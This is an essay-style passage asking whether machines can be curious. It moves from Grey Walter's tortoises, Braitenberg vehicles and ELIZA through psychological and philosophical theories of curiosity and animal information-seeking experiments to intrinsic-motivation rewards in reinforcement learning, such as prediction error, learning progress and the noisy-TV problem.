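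Joel Lehman and colleagues included both stories in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), compiled from 90 submissions by researchers. They call it a "greatest hits" collection, so it can't be used to estimate how often such things happen. But it is good evidence that they happen to competent people who wrote the scoring rule themselves. Neither case requires curiosity. Ofria's programs gained nothing by finding out about the test, and mutation and deletion are enough to explain why only those that stopped copying were left.

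### Machines that look curious

Other machines have looked curious to observers despite their simple mechanisms. In 1948 and 1949 the neurophysiologist William Grey Walter built two small three-wheeled robots, Elmer and Elsie, later known as the tortoises. He described them in *Scientific American* in 1950 and gave them the mock-Latin species name *Machina speculatrix* because they explored their surroundings.

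Each tortoise had a photocell and a switch that closed when something pushed the shell. One motor drove the front wheel and another steered it. Two vacuum tubes and a pair of relays connected the sensors to the motors. The photocell turned with the front wheel, so it always pointed in the direction the wheel was pulling.

| Signal | Steering motor | Drive motor | What an observer saw |
|---|---|---|---|
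| No light | Full speed | Half speed | The tortoise looped around the room as if searching |
| Moderate light | Off | Full speed | It headed for the lamp |
| Very bright light | Half speed | Full speed | It veered away |
| Shell touched | Alternating between full and half speed | Alternating between half and full speed | It pushed and turned until it was free, ignoring any light |

A low battery made the circuit less sensitive, so the tortoise would approach a lamp it had previously avoided as too bright. Walter put such a lamp in the tortoise's hutch, next to the charger, and a tortoise that was running low would return there.

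The tortoises also had a small front lamp that was lit only while the steering motor ran. In front of a mirror, the photocell picked up the lamp's reflection and the steering stopped, which switched off the lamp. With the reflection gone, the steering and the lamp came on again. The tortoise jigged and flickered at its own image, and Walter remarked that in an animal this might be taken as evidence of some self-awareness. Anyone with the circuit diagram could trace this behaviour to the lamp's wiring.

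In *Vehicles* (1984), the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg presented a series of thought experiments. One vehicle has two light sensors at the front and a motor for each of its two rear wheels. If each sensor speeds up the motor on its own side, a lamp on the left makes the left wheel turn faster, and the vehicle turns right, away from the lamp. If the wires are crossed, the vehicle turns towards the lamp and speeds at it. Braitenberg called the version with uncrossed wires a coward and the version with crossed wires aggressive.

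The wires can also slow the motors down. With uncrossed wires, the vehicle approaches a lamp and stops facing it. With crossed wires, it slows down near the lamp but gradually turns away, then speeds up until it comes near another one. Braitenberg called the crossed version an explorer. It has no memory to store what it has seen, though someone watching it go from lamp to lamp might well say that it was interested in each one and then got bored.

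Braitenberg concluded that inventing such a machine and watching what it does is easier than working out its wiring from its behaviour, because many different mechanisms can produce exactly the same behaviour. He thought observers tend to overestimate how complicated the mechanism is.

A machine can look curious without being weakly emergent. In a note to *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?*, Bedau (2008) says that typical Braitenberg vehicles are not weakly emergent, because one can usually see what they will do by thinking about their wiring for a minute.

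### The ELIZA effect

People attribute minds to even simpler things than this. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 people a short film of two triangles and a disc moving around a rectangle. All but one described the shapes as living beings, usually people, who chased, fought or hid from one another.

Joseph Weizenbaum saw the same tendency at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with ELIZA, a program he published in 1966. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. It searched the user's sentence for keywords, swapped words such as "my" and "your", and put part of the sentence into a ready-made reply. If someone mentioned their mother, it might ask to hear more about their family. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary had watched him work on the program for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. The tendency to credit a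 computer with understanding or feelings because of such replies is now called the ELIZA effect.

Asking questions is weak evidence that a program is curious. ELIZA asked questions all the time, but it used the answers only as material for further replies. Other programs that ask questions may use the answers differently.

### From unforeseen to curious

Being unpredictable does not make a system curious. A die is less predictable than Langton's ant, because anyone can work out the ant's path by following the rules, but in practice no calculation gives the next throw of a die. A program that calculates random-looking numbers is also unpredictable to anyone who doesn't have its seed. Yet neither the die nor the program looks for anything or finds one part of its surroundings more interesting than another.

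We could reply that randomness is the wrong kind of unpredictability. Berenstain makes a related objection to Bedau, whose definition counts even a patternless jumble as emergent if only simulation can produce it. She also requires the state to have a description shorter than a list of all its cells. The highway meets this requirement because it can be described as 104 steps, repeated. Taken literally, though, the requirement also allows long runs of calculated random numbers, because the program and its seed are a short description of them. A stricter test for patterns might exclude those numbers, but the highway would still pass it, even though the ant isn't curious.

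The ant responds only to the colour of the square it is on, so it treats a white square it has never visited exactly like one it has visited a hundred times. Given the same light and battery charge, the tortoise approaches a familiar lamp just as it would a new one. A good random-number generator could make Robot A's route unpredictable to its owner, but an hour spent bumping around the same corner would not make the robot any more likely to try another corner.

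## What curiosity is

When rats have nothing to look for in a maze, they prefer the sections they have not yet explored. Langton's ant and Walter's tortoises show no such preference. Most people would call the rats curious, but psychologists have never agreed on a definition of curiosity. *The psychology and neuroscience of curiosity* (Kidd and Hayden, 2015) gives this as one reason research on the subject has developed slowly.

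### A drive, a gap or a question

Daniel Berlyne, who began experimental work on curiosity in the 1950s, treated it as a drive like hunger. *A Japan-origin motivational framework for diversive and specific curiosity* lists the properties he thought aroused it: novelty, complexity, uncertainty and conflict. He called them collative because an animal can register them only by comparing, for instance, what it sees now with what it has seen before.

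Berlyne distinguished perceptual curiosity, which draws an animal to new sights and sounds and fades as they become familiar, from epistemic curiosity, the drive to acquire knowledge, which he thought was mostly human. He also distinguished specific curiosity, the desire for a particular piece of information, from diversive curiosity, which almost any stimulation will satisfy. Monkeys show specific curiosity when they work at a mechanical puzzle without a food reward, and rats show diversive curiosity when they wander into an unfamiliar part of a maze.

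The most influential later account, *The psychology of curiosity* by the economist George Loewenstein (1994), described curiosity as a feeling of deprivation that arises when people notice a gap in what they know. On this account, people who know nothing about a subject won't be curious about it, because they can't see what is missing. A little information should make them more curious, and closing the gap should end their curiosity. Curiosity should therefore be strongest when the gap is moderate.

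Kidd and Hayden describe two experiments that fit this prediction. In one, Kang and colleagues asked people how curious they were about the answers to trivia questions. People were least curious when they had no idea of the answer or felt sure of it, and most curious when they had a guess they didn't trust. They were willing to pay for answers they could have had for free after the session. In the other, Kidd and her colleagues showed infants aged seven and eight months objects appearing from three boxes in sequences that varied in predictability. The infants were most likely to look away at events that were either very predictable or very surprising. But an infant probably doesn't notice that it lacks knowledge, so this result supports the pattern Loewenstein predicted more than his explanation of it.

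Philosophers have mostly treated curiosity as a desire to know. This is a problem because toddlers and cats seem curious but probably have no concept of knowledge. Whitcomb (2010), in *Curiosity was framed*, first considers a comparison with thirst. Aristotle wanted H₂O without having the concept of H₂O, because he wanted it as water. But a toddler may have no concept at all for the state that would satisfy its curiosity. Whitcomb therefore argues that the content of curiosity is a question, such as "What is in the box?", so the toddler needs concepts only of the things the question is about.

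On Whitcomb's view, it still takes knowledge to satisfy the desire. He compares a convincing false answer to a pill that makes a hungry person feel well fed. The pill stops the person from looking for food without satisfying the hunger, and the false answer can stop an inquiry without satisfying the curiosity behind it. He also thinks his view explains why it sounds wrong to say "I know that it's raining, but I'm curious whether it is", and what is wrong with checking his alarm clock for the fifth time before going to sleep.

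Jane Friedman also holds that the content of curiosity is a question, and groups curiosity with wondering and suspending judgement. Haziza (2022), in *Curious to Know*, defends a refined version of the older view that curiosity is a desire to know. For machines, this dispute matters less than the point in Inan (2016), *Curiosity and Ignorance*, that being aware of one's ignorance does not by itself motivate anyone to inquire. Most of us know that we don't know how many bricks are in the house opposite, but we don't try to find out. Likewise, a robot could store an estimate of how uncertain it is about every corner of a flat and never go to look. There would be no reason to call the robot curious unless the estimate affected what it did.

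### Chance and novelty

Several kinds of behaviour look like curiosity but are not a search, for its own sake, for what one does not yet know.

Random variation can lead to discoveries without any search for information. Psychologists study this with a game in which players repeatedly choose among four options whose average payoffs drift over time. In an experiment that Kidd and Hayden describe, people's choices fitted a rule under which the chance of choosing an option rises with its expected payoff. Players following this rule still sometimes choose an option that seems worse, and occasionally find that it has improved. But the rule ignores how much they know about each option. If two options seem equally good, players are as likely to pick the one they tried a moment ago as the one they last tried fifty rounds earlier.

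Attraction to novelty is harder to separate from curiosity, because people usually know least about new things. In a version of the same game with pictures as the options, people were more likely to choose an unfamiliar picture, although its unfamiliarity had nothing to do with how well it paid. That could be curiosity or simply a liking for new pictures.

Laura Schulz and Elizabeth Bonawitz tested whether children would rather play with a new toy or a familiar one they didn't fully understand. A researcher and a child each pressed one lever on a red box at the same moment, and two puppets popped up in the middle, so the child couldn't tell which lever moved which puppet. The researcher then uncovered a new yellow box and left the child alone to play for a minute. These children preferred the familiar red box, but children who had seen the levers work separately played with it less. A wish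 to find out how the levers worked explains this difference, since a preference for novelty would have drawn both groups to the yellow box.

*Boredom and curiosity* also distinguishes boredom, which pushes an animal away from monotony towards almost anything more informative, from curiosity, which pulls it towards a source that will fill a particular gap in its knowledge. By this standard, Berlyne's diversive curiosity may be boredom, and the rats in the maze are a less certain example of curiosity than they first seemed.

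### Information as a means

People and animals also seek information because it helps them get something else. Decision theory gives a way to calculate how much the information is worth for that purpose.

Suppose a prize of 100 is in box A with probability 0.6 and otherwise in box B, and you may open only one box. Without looking first, you do best by choosing A, which wins you 0.6 × 100 = 60 on average. If you can look before you choose, you will always pick the right box and win 100, so looking is worth 40.

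In general, the value of information is the average payoff of the best choice you could make after each possible observation, minus the payoff of the best choice you could make without observing anything. In symbols, with *o* for an observation, *a* for an action and *U* for the payoff:

value = Σ P(*o*) × max over *a* of E[*U* | *a*, *o*] − max over *a* of E[*U* | *a*]

The same formula covers unreliable information. Suppose a hint points to the correct box 80% of the time, whichever box the prize is in. Following it is the best choice and makes the game worth 80, so the hint is worth 20. If the hint is right only 55% of the time, the probability of A becomes about 0.65 when it points to A and 0.55 when it points to B, so A remains the better choice either way.

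| What you can learn | Average payoff without it | Average payoff with it | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The location, before choosing | 60 | 100 | 40 |
| An 80% reliable hint, before choosing | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| A 55% reliable hint, before choosing | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| The location, after locking in A | 60 | 60 | 0 |

Information can therefore reduce uncertainty and still have no practical value. In the last row it removes all doubt, but the choice is already fixed, so the information can't change the payoff. If you paid 5 to look at that point, you would expect to end up with 55 instead of 60. The prize alone can't explain why anyone would pay to look then.

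Robot B's interest in the cupboard is practical in this way. If its owner fixed the route for the day, so that nothing B saw could change it, B would have no reason to open the door. People also explore more when exploring is more useful. Kidd and Hayden report that in games of repeated choice, players explore more when they have more rounds left to use what they learn.

This kind of information-seeking doesn't require a large brain. When the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, arrives on a new patch, it searches nearby for about 15 minutes and then makes long, directed movements. Kidd and Hayden describe this as a strategy that considers both the food the worm expects and what it can learn about where food is. They add that a network of three neurons could plausibly carry it out.

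### Monkeys that pay for useless news

Blanchard, Hayden and Bromberg-Martin (2015), in *Orbitofrontal cortex uses distinct codes for different choice attributes*, studied monkeys in a situation like the one in the last row of the table. Kidd and Hayden describe the design and report results from two animals. On each trial, two gambles appeared on a screen one after the other. Both offered a 50% chance of a drink, and a bar on each showed how large the drink would be. The gamble's colour indicated whether the monkey would learn the result early. The monkey chose a gamble by looking at it.

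If the monkey chose the informative gamble, it saw a cue that showed whether it had won, but after the other gamble it saw nothing that showed the result. In both cases any drink arrived after 2.25 seconds, and the monkey could not change the outcome while it waited. In the University of Rochester's account of the experiment, Hayden compared the choice to one between buying a scratch card and buying a ticket for a draw after the evening news.

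The monkeys preferred early news. To find out how much they valued it, the researchers varied the size of the drinks until the monkeys chose the two gambles equally often. They would choose the informative gamble even when its drink was up to about 25% smaller. If that gamble offered 75 units and the other offered 100, they would be accepting an average of 37.5 units instead of 50 in return for news they couldn't use. *Induction and Relief of Curiosity Elicit Parietal and Frontal Activity* gives the sacrifice as 20% to 33%. The monkeys also gave up more of their drink for news about larger drinks.

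Two monkeys are a small sample, but other animals make similar choices. Pigeons will choose an option that yields an average of two food pellets over one that yields three if the first comes with a signal that reliably predicts whether food will follow. In a mouse experiment led by Jennifer Bussell at Columbia University, two ports gave the same chance of water, but only one signalled in advance whether water would come. The Transmitter reports that the mice chose that port 78% of the time, and still preferred it when it gave 4 to 6 microlitres less water.

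The animals may not have known that the news was useless. Kidd and Hayden raise this problem for animal experiments in general, since a monkey may wrongly assume that what it learns will help later. The objection is less convincing here, because the animals made the same kind of choice over many trials and had plenty of chances to learn that the news changed nothing. Early news might also have saved the mice effort. They waited for the cue before licking at the informative port but started licking immediately at the other one, so bad news could have spared them some pointless licking.

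An animal could also have a general tendency to seek information because its ancestors benefited from doing so. *Latent learning, cognitive maps, and curiosity* (Wang and Hayden, 2020) defines curiosity as a desire for information without strategic motives, yet proposes that its purpose is to motivate learning that may be useful later. These claims are compatible because the usefulness of information can explain why animals have a drive to seek it, even if they aren't thinking about its usefulness when they do. Similarly, hunger exists because food keeps animals alive, but a hungry child who wants toast isn't thinking about survival.

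### Enjoying the wait

A stronger rival explanation is that the monkeys wanted the pleasure of looking forward to a drink. Kiyohito Iigaya and colleagues call this kind of pleasure savouring, and they developed the idea in *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice*.

Savouring alone does not explain the preference for early news. Suppose looking forward to a guaranteed drink is worth 10 to a monkey, and looking forward to nothing is worth 0. If each outcome has a 50% chance, early news is worth 5 on average. But looking forward to a 50% chance of a drink might also be worth 5, so the monkey gains nothing by finding out early. Iigaya and colleagues therefore add that surprise intensifies the anticipation that follows. If good news raises the value of anticipation from 10 to 14, while bad news leaves it at 0, early news is worth 7 on average and the monkey should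 choose it.

This account explains why the monkeys gave up more to learn whether they had won when the drinks were larger. A 50% gamble leaves a monkey equally uncertain whatever the size of the drink, so a monkey that valued only reducing that uncertainty would have no reason to give up more for a larger one. But a larger drink gives it more to savour. This doesn't settle the question, because people too may be more curious about a question when more depends on the answer.

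Another rival explanation is learned association. A cue that regularly comes before a drink becomes attractive itself, so the animal chooses the gamble that sometimes shows it. This explanation requires the good cue to attract the animal more than the bad cue repels it. Such an animal would be drawn to the good cue without any interest in the information it provides.

These explanations make different predictions when researchers vary the odds and the kind of outcome. Someone who wants to reduce uncertainty should be most interested when the chances are even, whether the outcome is good or bad. Someone who wants to savour should prefer news about good things. *Curiosity or savouring?* presents evidence that both uncertainty and the pleasantness of the outcome affect how much people seek information. Daddaoua, Lopes and Gottlieb (2016) found a similar mix in monkeys' eye movements in *Intrinsically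 motivated oculomotor exploration guided by uncertainty reduction and conditioned reinforcement*. The monkeys searched for cues that reduced their uncertainty, but they were also drawn to look at cues that meant good news.

Brain recordings have not settled the matter either. *The neural encoding of information prediction errors during non-instrumental information seeking* reports scalp recordings from people that fit both the idea that information is rewarding in itself and the savouring account. The Columbia mice were more likely to choose advance news when they had to wait longer for water. *Brain Cells Signaling the Value of Knowledge Discovered in Mice*, from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, presents this as some evidence that animals dislike uncertainty, but a longer wait also leaves more time for savouring.

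The choice between these explanations affects whether the monkeys count as curious. If they only savour the coming drink, they would prefer a cue that always signalled one, as long as they kept believing it. Such a cue would not satisfy a curious animal, at least on Whitcomb's account, because it would not give the animal knowledge. The monkey experiment is therefore good evidence that an animal can value information beyond its practical use, but weaker evidence that the animal wants to know. The children with the red box are a better example of curiosity, since neither lever signalled a treat. Their play could still have had a practical use, because knowing how the levers work makes it easier to bring up the puppet one wants.

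### Does curiosity have to be felt?

Loewenstein defines curiosity as a feeling of deprivation, and the philosopher Linda Zagzebski, whom Whitcomb cites, describes it as a blend of thought and feeling. If they are right, a machine that feels nothing cannot be curious, however persistently it explores.

The functional view defines curiosity by what it does. A system is curious if gaps in its information lead it to look for what is missing, if it seeks that information for its own sake, and if its interest declines once it has the answer. Kidd and Hayden come close to this view by treating curiosity as a drive for information that may be conscious or unconscious. The functional view lets us call an infant or a monkey curious without first finding out what its experience is like.

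Researchers also disagree about what curiosity feels like. Loewenstein describes it as an unpleasant feeling of deprivation, while Zagzebski says it is neither pleasant nor painful. In the trivia experiment, curiosity went with activity in brain areas that respond when people anticipate rewards. When Marieke Jepma and colleagues made people curious with blurred photographs, the active areas included ones that respond to unpleasant conditions. These researchers identified curiosity by what people wanted to find out, and could hardly have identified it by a single characteristic feeling.

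But we can identify a state by its signs without knowing what the state is. A doctor may recognise pain from a patient's wincing, yet someone who winces and feels nothing is not in pain. Those who think curiosity requires experience can likewise call a robot's exploration an imitation of curiosity. John Searle similarly pointed out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't leave anyone drenched.

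The rainstorm comparison fits some things a computer does better than others. A pocket calculator really adds, though not in the way a person does. Robot C's search for information is more like the addition than the rainstorm, because C really turns its camera towards the wind chime and gets better at predicting how the chime moves. If C feels nothing, it at most imitates the feeling of curiosity, while its search is still real. ELIZA's questions imitate the search as well.

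Whether the feeling is essential depends on whether curiosity is more like pain or more like memory. Pain that nobody feels seems impossible, but people remember phone numbers that they aren't thinking about. A historian can likewise remain curious about medieval taxes while she is thinking only about cooking dinner, which suggests that curiosity does not have to be felt at every moment. A defender of the experience view can reply that the historian would feel something if she thought about the taxes, while C might never feel anything.

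Two parts of the title question don't depend on this dispute: whether C does something nobody foresaw, and whether it leaves its cleaning to do it. Both concern C's behaviour and instructions. An unfelt drive could keep C beside the wind chime, neglecting the kitchen floor, for just as long as a felt one. The dispute does affect whether C is curious in the fullest everyday sense, and whether taking down the chime could frustrate it in a way that matters to C.

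## Programs written to be curious

Researchers have been building curiosity-like drives into programs since about 1990, without settling whether a machine could feel them. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, defined curiosity as the desire to improve a predictor of how an environment reacts. A program can act on that definition if it can measure how accurate its predictions are and turn the result into a reward.

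### The loop

Schmidhuber (2010) lists four parts that such a program needs. A world model predicts what will happen, a learning algorithm improves the model, an intrinsic reward measures the improvement, and a separate reinforcement learner adjusts the policy to bring in more of that reward. Suppose Robot C is next to the wind chime. One round of the loop goes like this:

1. From the current camera image and the action that the policy has picked, say a nudge with the bumper, the predictor calculates the next image.
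2. C carries out the nudge.
3. The camera records what the chime does.
4. C compares the recorded image with the predicted one and stores the difference as an error.
5. It calculates an intrinsic reward from this error and earlier ones.
6. The learning algorithm shifts the predictor's weights to make such errors smaller, and the policy's weights to make well-rewarded actions more probable.

The policy learns from a sum of two rewards:

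total reward = task reward + β × intrinsic reward

C's programmer chooses the number β. If β is zero, C is an ordinary cleaner. If β is very large, C will neglect the floor whenever there is something to learn.

### Three measures of interest

The simplest intrinsic reward is the prediction error. If an image has *n* pixels with the values *o*₁ to *o*ₙ, and the predictor calculated *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

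prediction error = (1/*n*) × Σ (*o*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ)²

The reward is the average squared difference between the predicted and real values. A policy trained on it learns to choose actions whose results the predictor gets wrong.

Learning progress is the amount by which the error falls:

learning progress = average error earlier − average error recently

A large error that never shrinks earns no reward under this measure. In a later review, Schmidhuber says he first used predictor errors as a reward in 1990 and predictor improvements in 1991. The 1991 system had a second network that learned how reliable the predictor was in each situation, and the reward was the change in that estimate. Schmidhuber tested the system in an artificial world of 100 states whose reactions were partly random and partly predictable. The predictor's error on the predictable reactions fell up to ten times faster than when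 the agent explored at random. However, random exploration is a weak baseline, and the experiment did not include an agent that sought errors.

A real robot never meets exactly the same situation twice, which makes progress harder to measure. If C compared its latest error only with the one before, it would earn a large reward for turning away from a flickering television to face a blank wall, although it would have learned nothing. Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues avoided this mistake in Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, a system they tested on a real robot in *The Playground Experiment*. The system sorts experiences into regions of similar situations and splits the regions as experiences accumulate. Each region has its own predictor and list of errors. To measure progress in a region, the system averages about 25 recent errors and compares the result with the same average 15 experiences earlier.

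Information gain measures a change in beliefs instead of a change in errors. Suppose a robot considers several hypotheses *h* about how a lever works. It gives each a probability P(*h*) before it pulls the lever and P(*h* | *o*) after the observation *o*. Then

information gain = Σ P(*h* | *o*) × log₂ [P(*h* | *o*) / P(*h*)]

If the lever is equally likely to light a lamp or ring a bell, one pull shows which it does, and the information gain is log₂(1/0.5), or 1 bit. A second pull adds no information. This calculation doesn't involve a prize, whereas the value of information in the two-box game depended entirely on one. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, treat information gain as the ideal curiosity reward but say it is hard to calculate, because the agent needs a probability for every way its world might work.

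### A corridor, a screen and some levers

Suppose a robot can spend its time in an empty corridor, in front of a screen of random static, or at a set of levers. After it has tried each for a while, its errors are as follows.

| Place | Earlier error | Recent error | Reward for error | Reward for progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty corridor | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Random static | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
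| Levers | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

A robot that seeks errors goes to the static on the screen and stays there, because practice never lowers its reward there. Practice has already made the levers less attractive by lowering their reward from 0.60 to 0.35.

A robot that seeks progress goes to the levers. Suppose its error there continues to fall, from 0.35 to 0.15, then 0.07, and finally 0.05, where it stays because one lever sticks at random. The robot's rewards are 0.20, 0.08, 0.02 and then zero. It then has no reason to stay, even though the levers are still less predictable than the corridor. What Robot C did next would depend on its reward for clean floor.

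Without the screen, the two robots would be hard to tell apart for some time, because the levers would offer both their highest reward. The progress-seeker can also give up too early. If the levers were so complicated that the first thousand pulls brought no improvement, it could not distinguish them from static and would leave.

### Surprise and noise

Researchers call the error-seeker's failure the noisy-TV problem. A result that Elmoznino and colleagues prove explains it in terms of surprise, which is −log₂ of the probability that the predictor gave to what it then observed. An event with a predicted probability of one half therefore carries 1 bit of surprise. For a predictor that draws ideal conclusions from its evidence,

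expected surprise = expected information gain + irreducible noise

Irreducible noise is the uncertainty that would remain even if the robot knew exactly how its surroundings work.

For example, a robot might face a lever that either lights a lamp every time or lights it at random half the time, and assign the two possibilities equal probability. It then predicts light with a probability of 0.75, which makes its expected surprise about 0.81 bits. A random lever would contribute 1 bit of noise per pull and a reliable one none, so the noise averages 0.5 bits. The other 0.31 bits are what the robot can expect to learn about which kind of lever it has. If the lamp stays dark once, the lever must be the random kind, and every later pull brings 1 bit of surprise, all of it noise. A reward for surprise therefore rises from an expected 0.81 bits to 1 bit per pull, even though the robot has nothing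 left to learn.

In a world without noise, the last term is zero, and surprise is as good a guide as information gain. Surprise is a poor guide to static because, once the robot has learned that the screen is random, all of its surprise comes from noise.

Elmoznino and colleagues also demonstrated the failure in a simulation. A policy chose where to measure an unknown surface that was divided into a fixed checkerboard of squares with noisy or quiet measurements. A policy trained on surprise headed for the noisy squares. Its measurements became less useful as training went on, and ended up worse than measurements at random points.

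### Curiosity in video games

Even ordinary scenes contain a lot of noise for agents that see through a camera. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, give the example of leaves moving in a breeze. An agent that tries to predict every pixel will keep making errors about the leaves, which have nothing to do with its actions. The team thought nobody had a practical way to measure learning progress, so they kept rewarding prediction error but restricted what the agent had to predict.

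Their program trains one network to work out, from the images before and after an action, which action the agent took. To do this, the network condenses each image into 288 numbers, called features. Training gives it no reason to preserve the leaves, since they don't help to identify the action. A second network uses the current features and the action to predict the next features. The reward is

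intrinsic reward = (η/2) × ‖predicted features − actual features‖²

where the double bars mean that one squares the 288 differences and adds them up, and η sets the scale.

The first test was a nine-room maze in VizDoom, a research version of the game Doom. The agent received a reward of 1 if it found a vest within 2,100 steps, and nothing otherwise. When the agent started 270 steps from the vest by the best route, a standard learning algorithm scored 0%, and the same algorithm with the curiosity reward scored 100%. VIME, an earlier method based on information gain, averaged 46.1%, though it used a different underlying algorithm and the figure came from another team. From 350 steps away, the standard algorithm never succeeded, while the curious agent got a perfect score in 66% of runs. The team ran each method three times, so that presumably means two of the three runs.

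Two further checks support the result. When Pathak and colleagues replaced the curiosity reward with random numbers, no agent reached the vest, so adding just any reward was not enough. They also filled 40% of the agent's view with white noise. The curious agent still scored 100%, but a version that predicted raw pixels did much worse than it had without the noise.

In Super Mario Bros., the agent's only reward was curiosity. It got through more than 30% of the first level and learned to dodge and kill enemies without being directly rewarded for doing so. Pathak and colleagues suggest it learned this because dying early confined it to a small part of the game, where its predictions were already good. The agent could not get past a pit 38% of the way through the level, because clearing it takes a particular sequence of 15 to 20 key presses.

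The team then ran the trained policy on other levels without further learning. It did badly on the second level, which looks darker, but on the third it covered an average distance of 319, against 42 for an agent that had trained only there. Further training on the third level with the curiosity reward reduced the average distance to 97. The agent kept getting stuck at the same point, and everything before it had become predictable, so the reward nearly vanished and the policy got worse. The team loosely compare this to boredom.

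In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues tested the error reward in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. They did not reward the agents for points and hid the signal that a game had ended. In some games an agent can score well by staying alive, so that signal would have revealed part of the goal. The curious agents collected more points than randomly acting ones in 75% of the Atari games with Pathak's features, and in 70% with features from an untrained network.

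Random play is easy to beat, but some individual results were striking. A curious agent trained on 2,048 simultaneous copies of Super Mario Bros. discovered 11 levels. When curious agents controlled both paddles in Pong, their rallies grew so long that the game software broke down, cycling through background colours and no longer responding to the controls.

These scores partly reflect how people design games. In Breakout, every hit removes bricks and leaves a more complicated pattern, so the actions that earn points also show the agent something new. Burda and colleagues suggest that designers use novelty to guide players through a game. The method can fail in games where seeking novelty doesn't earn points, and in a few games the curious agents did worse than random ones.

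The noisy-TV problem did not arise in the games, so Burda and colleagues created it in a nine-room maze with a reward only at the far end. Before they added a television, agents without curiosity never found the goal, while curious ones typically learned to reach it every time. They then added the television, along with an action that changed the channel at random. The curious agents learned far more slowly, although some reached the goal consistently after much longer training.

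Pathak's features could not filter out this television. They leave out whatever the agent's actions don't affect, but here the agent changed the picture by pressing the button, and a sudden change of picture was the best evidence that it had done so.

### Later remedies

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, gave the predictor a different target. A fixed network with random weights turns each image into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to produce the same list. The second network makes larger errors on unfamiliar images, so its error measures novelty and can be used as a reward. The fixed network always produces the same output for the same image, which removes one source of noise. An agent using this reward beat the average human score in Montezuma's Revenge, a game known for rarely rewarding the player. The team believed this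 was the first method to do so without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state.

A television that keeps showing new pictures can still attract such an agent. In *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021) therefore trained the predictor to estimate how noisy each outcome would be, and subtracted that estimate from the prediction error. The agent may still be drawn to the screen early on, before it has learned to estimate the noise.

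Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, returned to learning progress and made it efficient enough to use with large images. Their program trains a second network to estimate the error expected from the predictor's previous version, so it doesn't need to keep old copies of the predictor. The reward is that expected error minus the current one, both on a logarithmic scale. They prove that, under certain assumptions about the noise, this reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero.

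One of their tests used the underpowered car in a valley. An extra action froze the car and replaced its readings with random numbers, much like the remote control in the maze. The table gives the share of possible positions and speeds that each method reached, averaged over five runs.

| Intrinsic reward | Without the noise | With the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several predictors | 91.2% | 61.0% |
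| Error in Pathak's features | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |

Noise reduced the learning-progress agent's exploration the least, but several other agents explored more without noise. With noise, its lead over the disagreement method was small compared with the variation between runs. Hou and colleagues still describe exploration in noisy environments as an open problem.

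Rewards for prediction error are still used despite this. *What You Think is What You See* (2026) presents a method for training agents built on models that process images and text. Before each action, the model writes a prediction of the next state. The program compares the model's internal representation of that prediction with an encoding of the next image, and adds a reward that grows with the mismatch.

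### Predictors that learn only from their context

Most of these methods update a predictor's weights, which takes many small steps. A large sequence model, such as a language model, can also improve its predictions without changing its weights, through in-context learning, because its input includes earlier observations. Elmoznino and colleagues asked whether such a model could supply the reward for training a curious policy.

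There is a proof that no reward calculated from a finite number of a model's predictions can match the information gain, on average, in every environment where outcomes are partly random and also depend on the current state.

Measuring ordinary learning progress requires the improved model to predict the same step again, but an in-context model predicts only what comes next. The team therefore proposed hiding one observation from the model's input and measuring how much worse it predicts the later ones. But an observation can help with later predictions without revealing anything about how the world works. Suppose Robot C slips on wet tiles and may slide into either the hall or the kitchen. Seeing the fridge shows that it is in the kitchen, which improves its next prediction even if its model of the flat and wet tiles is already complete. The proposed reward counts that improvement as learning.

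The answer changes when outcomes depend only on the action and the hidden rules. In the code-breaking game Mastermind, the reply to a guess depends on the guess and the secret code, and earlier guesses make no difference. Asking the model to predict the same guess again is then equivalent to going back a step, so it can supply ordinary learning progress too. Elmoznino and colleagues proved that the two rewards lie on either side of the ideal one:

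average hidden-observation reward ≤ information gain ≤ average learning progress

The lower value approaches the information gain as more observations follow the one in question, whereas the upper value does so only as more observations precede it, when little is left to learn.

In ordinary Mastermind, policies trained on surprise did about as well as those trained on the other two rewards. The team then added noise by choosing one colour per game and replacing any guessed peg of that colour with a random one before scoring. Policies trained on surprise now did worse than random guessing, while those trained on the other two rewards still did well. The results were similar in a game about discovering how potions transform stones.

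All of these experiments use environments from the favourable class. A robot moving around a flat falls outside that class, because what it sees next depends on where it is. The hidden-observation reward might still be useful there, and the team consider it the best approximation available to an in-context model, but they have not shown that it works. The proofs also assume an ideal predictor, and the team point out that large general-purpose models are often poorly calibrated.

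### Programmed interest and its objects

Someone wrote each of these rewards, so a critic can say that the curiosity is itself programmed. The reply is that the programmer defined how to measure interest but, like the parents who wanted an inquisitive child, left open what would be interesting. Pathak's reward formula has no term for enemies, and nobody told the Pong agents to play long rallies. Oudeyer and colleagues report that their robot's activities grew more complex in a developmental sequence that nobody had designed by hand.

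The noisy TV also supports the reply, although it is an example of failure. Programmers who reward prediction error hope the agent will explore, but the same formula can produce an agent that sits in front of static. Its attraction to the television comes from the formula and whatever happens to be in the room, whereas a scripted interest would require a rule about televisions in the code.

The reply therefore refutes the claim that the programmer picked each object of the program's curiosity, though it does not address whether the drive is the robot's own. The programmer still limits what those objects can be. Robot C has no microphone, so it cannot become interested in the chime's notes. Pathak's features leave out swaying leaves by design. The value of β determines how much cleaning C will give up for an interesting object. An agent whose only reward is prediction error cannot conclude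 that static is a waste of time and adopt a better measure.

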